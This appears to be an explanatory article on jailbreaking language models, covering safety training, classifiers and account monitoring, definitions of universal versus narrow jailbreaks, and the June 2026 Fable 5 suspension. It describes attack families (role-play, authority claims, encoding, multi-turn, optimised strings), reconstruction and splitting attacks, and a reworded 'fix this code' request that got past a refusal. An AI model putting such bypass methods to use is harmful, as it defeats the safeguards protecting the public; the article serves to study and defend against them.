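# Jailbreaking language models: general override of safety training and narrow evasion on single topics

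## Safety training, refusals and the other safeguards on a deployed model

A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse of a deployed model: training it to refuse harmful requests, separate systems that screen its inputs and outputs, rules about who may use it and for what, and monitoring. Some jailbreaks unlock most harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity, while others work on only one topic.

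The term "jailbreak" may come from Unix, where an administrator could confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail". It became popular among iPhone owners who removed Apple's limits on what software their phones would run, and by early 2023 users were applying it to ChatGPT. Unlike a phone jailbreak, which alters the phone, a chatbot jailbreak normally leaves the model unchanged, so the user has to enter it again in each new conversation.

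Developers differ somewhat on what a jailbreak has to get past. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its flagship model in September, defines them more narrowly as prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training". The difference matters because a prompt can overcome a deployed model's training and still be stopped by its other safeguards.

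### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this stage, the model will continue a chemistry lesson or a threatening letter equally well, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then show it many examples of instructions followed by good answers, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make similar answers more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

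Safety training, the part that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses the same methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of it at OpenAI. In the older version, the model learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer version, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, focuses on the answer. Trainers give a reasoning model a prompt and a written specification for the relevant category of risk, record its reasoning and answer, and discard the unsafe answers. They then train the model on the remaining examples with the specification removed, so that it learns to follow the rules without being shown them.

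In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it would have been. A curt refusal gets a small reward, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative gets a larger one.

A refusal, in which the model itself declines a request, is an output like any other. Training makes refusals probable for certain inputs, but no one writes code that forbids an answer. The probability of a refusal therefore depends on how the request is worded. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with the older kind of safety training, two requests for the same dual-use technical information (information with both legitimate and harmful applications). The model fully answered the neutrally worded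 request and refused the one that sounded slightly more like preparation for harm.

Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, without a jailbreak. The runs differed only in the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts produced different outcomes across runs, varying between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. These figures probably overstate how unstable refusal is for high-stakes requests. Noise in the automated grading caused some of the changes, and the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, while the 15 prompts about self-harm produced stable results.

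The strongest models come closer to behaving as if they were following a fixed rule. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology prompts and 99.8% of the most severe ones, compared with 94.3% of the most severe ones for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some responses were still unsafe, and an attacker can try more than once.

### The layers around the model

Developers therefore put other safeguards around the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth" and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover.

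Safety classifiers provide much of the protection on a deployed model. They are separate automated systems that check inputs, outputs or internal signals and block those they classify as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds a classifier by writing a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and allow, and producing training data from those rules. The classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, and to its successors. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

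Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, Fable 5's safety margin covered almost all of biology, and its classifier blocked ordinary questions about lab results. In August 2026, a revised classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

Fable passes most blocked requests to a weaker model, using Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The rationale is that the weaker model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. Some blocked requests, such as attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, get no substitute answer.

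Other classifiers monitor a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Some patterns in these numbers tend to precede harmful output. OpenAI began using activation classifiers in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

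These safeguards apply to single conversations, but a patient user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several. OpenAI therefore also tracks accounts. An account that crosses a risk threshold may face closer monitoring, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra itself also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus models.

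Vetted access, by contrast, gives verified professionals more than the public gets. In tests that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, the demonstration attacks defenders use to confirm that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous assistance stay in place. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the small group of early testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

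### One request, stage by stage

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-6 Astra for a working exploit against another company's servers. A fast topical classifier scans the conversation and checks only whether it touches one of the areas OpenAI guards most closely, which are biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. This conversation does, so the system sends it to a slower monitor called the "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare responses with a list of threats.

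Astra, meanwhile, produces its response. To a plain request it will very probably refuse, and the matter ends there.

Suppose the person uses a jailbreak to make the same request, and the model starts to write the exploit instead of refusing. Activation classifiers may detect that an exploit is coming and pause the text before the user sees it, and the safety reasoner can match the response to its list and block it. One response may still get through, but OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and each exchange gives the classifiers another chance to detect it. Repeated attempts can also bring the account to the attention of human reviewers.

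OpenAI measured how far these events can come apart on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its automated search had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in at least one domain, in this case cybersecurity alone. OpenAI ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
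| Jailbreak, blocking switched on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbroken model kept almost all of its skill, and safeguards outside the model blocked most of what it then produced. The final result of zero applies to this one attack, which OpenAI had already studied and patched against.

The reverse mismatch occurs when a harmless question falls inside Fable 5's safety margin and the classifier blocks it, although the model itself might well have answered. OpenAI wants some disagreement of this kind between the layers. It carries out biology safety training separately from classifier training so that an input that defeats one layer is less likely to defeat the other.

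### What jailbreaking is not

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may act on a sentence in an email as if the user had typed it. The attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. The two can overlap, because hidden text can contain a jailbreak. OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using. Such an attempt may be harmless in itself, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to discuss something other than the shop.

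Changing a model's weights is a different operation again, although MITRE, an American research organisation, includes it under *LLM Jailbreak* in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It requires a copy of the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. In 2026 researchers removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 within minutes on consumer hardware. Users of the altered model need no clever prompt, and anyone who runs it on their own machine also avoids the developer's classifiers and account monitoring. From here on, "jailbreak" refers only to attacks made through a model's inputs.

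Finally, an answer can look alarming without breaking any rule. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It intends to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk dual uses, such as developing new exploits. Taking apart existing malware to see how it works counts as benign, as do questions about historical vulnerabilities. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy likewise permits a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not practical detail. A screenshot of a chatbot discussing malware is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak unless one knows what the developer meant to block, and for whom.

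### Families of technique

MITRE lists nine common prompting strategies and adds automated methods, and most of these fit into five families. Role-play and framing place the request inside a story, a hypothetical or an assumed character, so that a harmful answer looks like part of a legitimate task. Claims of authority present the user as someone entitled to the answer, or the request as an instruction that overrides the model's earlier ones. Transformed text disguises the request through translation, encoding or euphemism, making it less like the examples used to train the model to refuse. Long or multi-turn contexts let the attacker approach the goal gradually, through messages that may each look unremarkable alone. Machine-optimised strings are produced by a program that searches for text to make a refusal less likely. The resulting text can read as gibberish, and the search can work with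 access to the model's weights or with queries alone.

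## General override and narrow evasion: where the line runs

Two jailbreaks from the same family can differ greatly in how many forbidden questions they get a model to answer. One role-play scenario may work for a single question, while another works for almost any question asked inside the story.

Let *s*(*d*) be the share of harmful requests in domain *d* that a technique gets a model to answer, where a domain is an area of misuse such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique for which *s*(*d*) is high in at least one domain. A general override is the limiting case. It suppresses refusal on every topic, so *s*(*d*) approaches 1 in every domain unless another safeguard blocks the requests. A narrow evasion gets one topic or task past the safeguards but leaves them working for other requests, so *s*(*d*) stays low even in the domain where the evasion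 succeeds.

Many techniques fall between these definitions. A prompt that gets a model to comply with 40% of cybersecurity requests is too broad to count as narrow and too unreliable to count as universal. No one can fully demonstrate a general override, because every test uses a finite list of requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models for the research organisation FAR.AI in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A technique that succeeded on all of their requests might still fail on fraud or self-harm.

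### Three senses of "universal"

In most research on defences, a "universal" technique is one that works on most of what an attacker might ask within one domain, such as chemical weapons. It may or may not work in other domains.

"Universal" can also mean general across domains, and the two senses are easily confused. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests for a given model". Elsewhere AISI describes them as techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", which sounds considerably broader. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its best-known comparison, of two systems released six months apart, covered only biological misuse, so it does not show that either attack worked on every topic.

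Generality across models, usually called transfer, is a separate matter. A technique may unlock every domain on one model and nothing on another, and a narrow evasion may work on every model on the market. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation of why text jailbreaks can transfer at all. They begin with two imaginary networks that compute exactly the same function but represent their inputs differently inside. Because the networks agree on every input, a change to the input affects both equally. A change made directly to one network's internal representation usually does little to the other. If the second representation is a random rotation of the first, the expected size of the transferred effect, as a fraction of the original, is roughly

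√(2 / π*H*)

where *H* is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, as in some small language models, that comes to about 1%.

Real models only approximate one another's behaviour, so text jailbreaks transfer unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised a string of text against two models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across those 14 models, and seemed higher on models that shared an underlying language model with the original two. From here on, "universal" refers to generality on one model, and "transfer" to generality across models.

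### The definitions in use

Xander Davies, who leads work on jailbreaks at AISI, defines universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks* as those that let users "carry out harmful processes that require many model interactions". He compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, and contrasts this with a model saying something toxic once. His definition includes no percentage, but it is demanding because the recipe has to keep working as the user's questions change.

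Anthropic's researchers share this concern with long processes and tie the definition to a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires a technique to work reliably on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and to produce detailed, specific answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases this more loosely as "a majority of target queries", but the researchers applied a stricter standard in practice. They gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called an attack "universal" only if it answered all eight. An attack that answered more than five counted as a "high-risk vulnerability", a useful term for some attacks between narrow and universal.

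OpenAI defines the term by what it offers prizes for. To win its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), an entrant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a fresh chat. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five biology questions. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 in July and made the programme ongoing.

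FAR.AI's test is the easiest to apply to new results because it sets a percentage. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. (They also write "at least 75%", which lowers the threshold by one request.) Each domain has 72 requests. Half ask for technical information that is harmful in itself, and half state a harmful aim openly. A technique that unlocked all 36 requests of one kind would still need to unlock about half of the other kind to qualify.

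| Source | What one technique must achieve | Domains required |
|---|---|---|
| Davies | Consistent, accurate help with a harmful process that needs many interactions | Not specified |
| Sharma and colleagues | Detailed answers to the "vast majority" of queries | One |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Answers to all eight test questions | One group of weapons topics |
| OpenAI, 2025 bounty | Answers to all ten test questions with one prompt | Biology and chemistry together |
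| Timm and colleagues | Success on more than 75% of 72 requests | At least one of five |

These definitions also differ on what counts as one technique. If every role-play prompt counted as the same technique, role-play as a whole would be "universal", and the term would be useless. OpenAI took the strictest view in 2025, when it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got a model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. Timm and colleagues fix a template and its settings and change only the harmful request inside it. Sharma and colleagues allow a "prompting approach", possibly automated, so the wording may change between questions. A method that rewords the prompt for each question could therefore be a universal jailbreak under Sharma and colleagues' definition but win only the smaller prize from OpenAI.

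### The safety margin and Anthropic's three grades

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the June dispute over that model's safeguards was ending, sorts jailbreaks into three grades: minor, narrow harmful and universal. The grades make sense only in relation to the safety margin.

Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier's boundary falls before the point where harm begins, and the requests between the two make up the margin. According to Anthropic, the margin includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding software flaws that other tools can already find. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier launches.

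The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that makes requests look slightly safer than they are will work mainly on requests close to the boundary, which are probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the company actually wants to prevent, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of such behaviours. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June 2026 as minor.

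The three grades combine how harmful the unlocked behavior is with how much of it a technique unlocks. A technique that unlocked the whole safety margin and nothing beyond it would be broad but still minor. The border between minor and narrow harmful is also blurred, since Anthropic says that minor jailbreaks sometimes extend "into ambiguously harmful behavior", so two people could agree on what a model produced and still grade it differently.

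Because the boundary can move, the number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of safety. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests and so creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, whose number may rise even as the system becomes harder to misuse. Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5's biology classifier had the reverse effect. In July, a trick for getting an ordinary biology question past the classifier was a minor jailbreak, but by September many such questions needed no trick. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

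### Three invented techniques

An invented example shows how averages can hide the difference between broad and narrow techniques. Suppose a tester tries three techniques on ten harmful requests in each of five domains and counts the successes:

| Technique | Cyber | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 88% |
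| B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

Technique A unlocks more than 75% of the requests in every domain, so it is universal in all five and comes close to a general override. B and C have the same average, but only B is universal by FAR.AI's test, because it unlocks 90% of the cyber requests. Someone planning a cyberattack would find B about as useful as A, while C would fail four times out of five. Readers couldn't see this difference between B and C if a tester published only the averages.

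C is hard to classify. The same two requests in each domain may succeed every time, perhaps because their wording suits the technique, which would make C a collection of narrow evasions. Or every request may have a 20% chance of success on each attempt. If those attempts are independent, trying each request ten times would unlock about 89% of them, and C would become universal in all five domains for anyone willing to keep trying. Larsen's repeated runs showed that chance affects refusals even without a jailbreak, so a tester has to repeat the requests to find out which kind of technique C is.

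Small samples can also overstate a technique's success rate. A technique with a true success rate of 60% would succeed on at least 8 of 10 requests about 17% of the time. With 72 requests, as in FAR.AI's test, its chance of reaching 75% would be below 1%.

### Why breadth matters for harm in many steps

A single alarming answer is seldom enough to cause a disaster. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model substantially helps a non-expert with a chemical or biological weapon only if it meets three conditions. It has to be reliable, because non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims. It has to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. Its answers also have to be detailed and correct, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a difficult procedure.

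The effect of many steps is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a project has *n* steps, each of which needs one successful answer, and that a technique succeeds with probability *p* on each try. With *k* independent tries at each step, the chance of completing all the steps is

*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>*n*</sup>

For a project of ten steps:

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Three tries per step |
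|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 10 million | 0.08% |
| 75% | 6% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

An attacker using a technique that only just meets FAR.AI's threshold would therefore usually fail with one try at each step and usually succeed with three. A technique that works 20% of the time would be nearly useless for the whole project in either case, although it would still produce many individual answers that could be shown in screenshots.

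The jump from 6% to 85% depends heavily on the tries being independent. If the technique always works on three-quarters of the requests and never on the rest, the chance stays near 6% however many times the attacker tries. The attacker also has to notice that a try has failed, which is hard when the model gives a plausible wrong answer instead of refusing, especially for the non-experts Sharma and colleagues have in mind. Further tries also give classifiers and account monitoring more chances to catch the attacker.

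The calculation can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who already knows how to do seven of the ten steps needs help with only three, and at 75% per try has about a 42% chance of getting all three on the first attempt. A narrow evasion could be enough for an expert who needs help with only one step. Anthropic generally rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, but its draft rating scale lets reviewers raise the rating when a single output is dangerous enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

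### Hard cases

AISI found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that, according to OpenAI, produced prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. It was a universal jailbreak within one domain, and the finding alone is no reason to call it a general override. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to break into computers. Breadth within the domain matters more, and Anthropic's draft scale measures it by counting the distinct attack tasks a technique works on. A technique that works on only a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

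Whether a disguised request is a narrow evasion depends on how widely the disguise can be reused. A euphemism for one substance helps with that substance, but the next topic needs a new one. A general method of rewording can hide many topics, and if it works on most of a domain's requests, it is a universal jailbreak, even though the safeguards would still block the same requests in plain words. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate jailbreaks, describes existing attacks as generally starting with a harmful request and concealing its intent. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had used substitutions, metaphors and riddles against an older Anthropic system, whose output classifier could not see the user's message. They replaced its input classifier with one that judged the response together with the request, which made this kind of disguise harder to sustain.

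An attacker may split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and put them all in one prompt for the model to put together. Cunningham and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack. The complete harmful request reappears once the model starts to answer, so a classifier that monitors the whole exchange has a good chance of detecting it. As with any other reusable technique, the method is universal if it works for most requests in a domain.

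Splitting a task across separate questions is harder to classify, because each answer may be acceptable and only the combination harmful. *s*(*d*) cannot capture this, since it counts harmful requests and there may be no single harmful request. FAR.AI's results do not measure it either, because Timm and colleagues excluded technical requests that become harmless once the stated intent is removed. Their example is a question about getting a gun in order to shoot a crowd, which without the intent is just a question about getting a gun.

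Splitting is best understood as a narrow evasion that the attacker must rebuild for each project. The general idea is reusable, but the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and a non-expert may not. Some information also can't be requested in a harmless form. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters check the conversation so far, because harmful intent may be spread over several turns. An attacker who starts a new conversation for each question avoids that check, although OpenAI's monitoring of whole accounts may still reveal the pattern.

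A prompt may stop a model from refusing while a separate classifier still blocks the answer. This counts as a jailbreak under OpenAI's narrower definition, but not as a jailbreak of the deployed system, because the safeguards as a whole worked. OpenAI's bounty rules follow the broader view, since a winning prompt has to get its answers "without prompting moderation". The distinction can be hard to see from outside, because a weaker model answers most of the requests that Fable's classifiers block, so an answer that a user receives after a block may not have come from Fable.

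Anthropic lists several activities that its cybersecurity classifiers are not designed to stop, including fraud without a technical component, cheating in games and solving captchas. Other classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. If no safeguard is meant to prevent an answer, getting that answer is not a jailbreak, even if someone else finds it undesirable. The same is true of persuading Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which Anthropic publishes anyway.

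A gap in coverage looks similar, but in that case the policy forbids the answer and the safeguards miss the request. AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Testers therefore need to try each request in plain form first, so that they do not credit a jailbreak with an answer the system would have given without it. Timm and colleagues ran this check, and every model declined almost all the plain requests in chemistry and explosives, the fields where their experts had disagreed most about the requests.

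### A difference of kind or of degree?

The case that general override and narrow evasion differ in kind rests on what happens inside the model. To refuse a harmful request, the model has to register it as harmful, and that has to lead to a refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either step. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), a study of a proposed defence, found that the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal separate in certain layers of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It proposes that some attacks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

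If that is right, a technique that suppresses refusal should work on many topics, because refusal is the same response in each case, while a technique that avoids triggering refusal should work only where it hides the harm. The distinction would also help developers decide what to repair, since the first technique exploits a fault in the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and the second exploits a fault in recognizing harm.

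Whether a jailbreak suppresses refusal or avoids triggering it does not reliably indicate how broadly it works. A reusable disguise may keep requests across a whole domain from triggering refusal, which makes it universal without suppressing anything. Suppression can also be partial, enough for mildly harmful requests but not for the worst. Outside testers of commercial models usually see only the model's answers, so they cannot observe either mechanism.

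One argument that general override and narrow evasion differ only in degree is that many techniques fall between the two, both in success rate and in the number of domains where they work. Success rates can take any value from 0 to 100%, and the thresholds are conventions. If FAR.AI raised its threshold from 75 to 85%, technique A in the invented example would no longer count as universal in chemistry, though the technique would be the same. Most of the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found by random search worked in only one domain, while those designed by an expert more often worked in three or more.

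That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the range of topics a jailbreak works on depends on the safeguards as well as the technique. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took his team about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. In FAR.AI's tests, the number of expert-designed jailbreaks that were universal in biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains showed no comparable improvement. A technique that suppressed refusal completely could still fail in biology if a good classifier protected that domain, and its results would make the difference between general override and narrow evasion look like a matter of degree.

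Degree is a better basis than kind for classifying jailbreaks, because testers can count the requests a jailbreak unlocks on any model and state how many domains those requests cover. The claim that general override and narrow evasion differ in kind is a hypothesis about why some jailbreaks unlock many requests and others few. Testers can check it with the outside classifiers switched off. If it is right, a technique that suppresses refusal on chemistry requests should also work on cyber requests it has never been tried on, while a disguise made for chemical terms should not.

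## The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a model. The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic published a draft scale soon after the restrictions ended.

### From release to suspension

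Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

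On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

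Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. in which the caller gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

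According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

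On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, received a copy of the Amazon report from Anthropic and has given the most detailed public description of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. Asking the models to fix the code instead worked, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

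Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris may be describing the same thing, since a script that tests a security patch often works by trying to trigger the flaw.

A model has to find a flaw before repairing it. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris considers the whole exchange ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass."

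Whether it was a jailbreak depends on the part of the output. Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so the patches broke no rule. Finding flaws that other models can also find falls largely within the safety margin, so getting Fable to do it after a refusal was a minor jailbreak. The exploit is harder to rate as minor, because exploit development is among the high-risk uses that Anthropic means to block.

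Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same work. Many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic names eight models that attempted the exploit, and all of them succeeded, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were available elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, because strong and weak models may find catalogued and planted flaws equally easily. A more informative test would use code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether asking Fable 5 to repair the code gets it to reveal them.

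Much of this record comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison and chose the outside expert. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. The government said much less publicly. Anthropic says the directive contained no specific details of the security concern, and the public heard the government's case mainly from Sacks and unnamed sources.

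### Pliny's claim

A red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 that month. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described using several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

This claim was much broader than Amazon's, since it covered several domains. Screenshots of selected answers cannot establish that breadth because they do not show how many other requests failed. They also do not show whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

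An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In the company's view, a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Two weeks later, Anthropic used the term more broadly, calling even an intrusion into the safety margin a "minor jailbreak". Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, took the opposite view to the spokesperson, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable's protection against cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

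Some accounts confuse Pliny's claim with Amazon's. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) names Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the suspension, whereas Anthropic and Axios trace the suspension to the Amazon report. The post may still have played a part, since CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports that officials were alarmed by both Amazon's findings and another researcher's claim.

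### Anthropic's argument against withdrawal

Anthropic's statement of 12 June contains an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks.
2. This jailbreak gave no capability gain, meaning that it let an attacker do nothing beyond what other available tools already allow.
3. Monitoring and fixes limit the harm from whatever jailbreaks remain.
4. A narrow jailbreak is therefore no reason to withdraw a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

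**Few people dispute that every model has narrow jailbreaks.** Hall's employer, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against its catalogue of known ones. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut the Fable 5 testing short. The counts don't measure how serious each jailbreak was, and 0DIN sells a scanner for finding them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a bypass, and CNAS argues that developers can make the search very difficult.

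The administration objected that Fable was not like other models. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A weakness that is tolerable in other models may not be tolerable in one that is unusually dangerous without its safeguards. The first premise can therefore be true and still be a weak defense of Fable, unless this weakness exposed nothing unusual.

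**This jailbreak gave no capability gain.** About 100 cybersecurity professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how they saw the model than of what the jailbreak did. The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model at this work.

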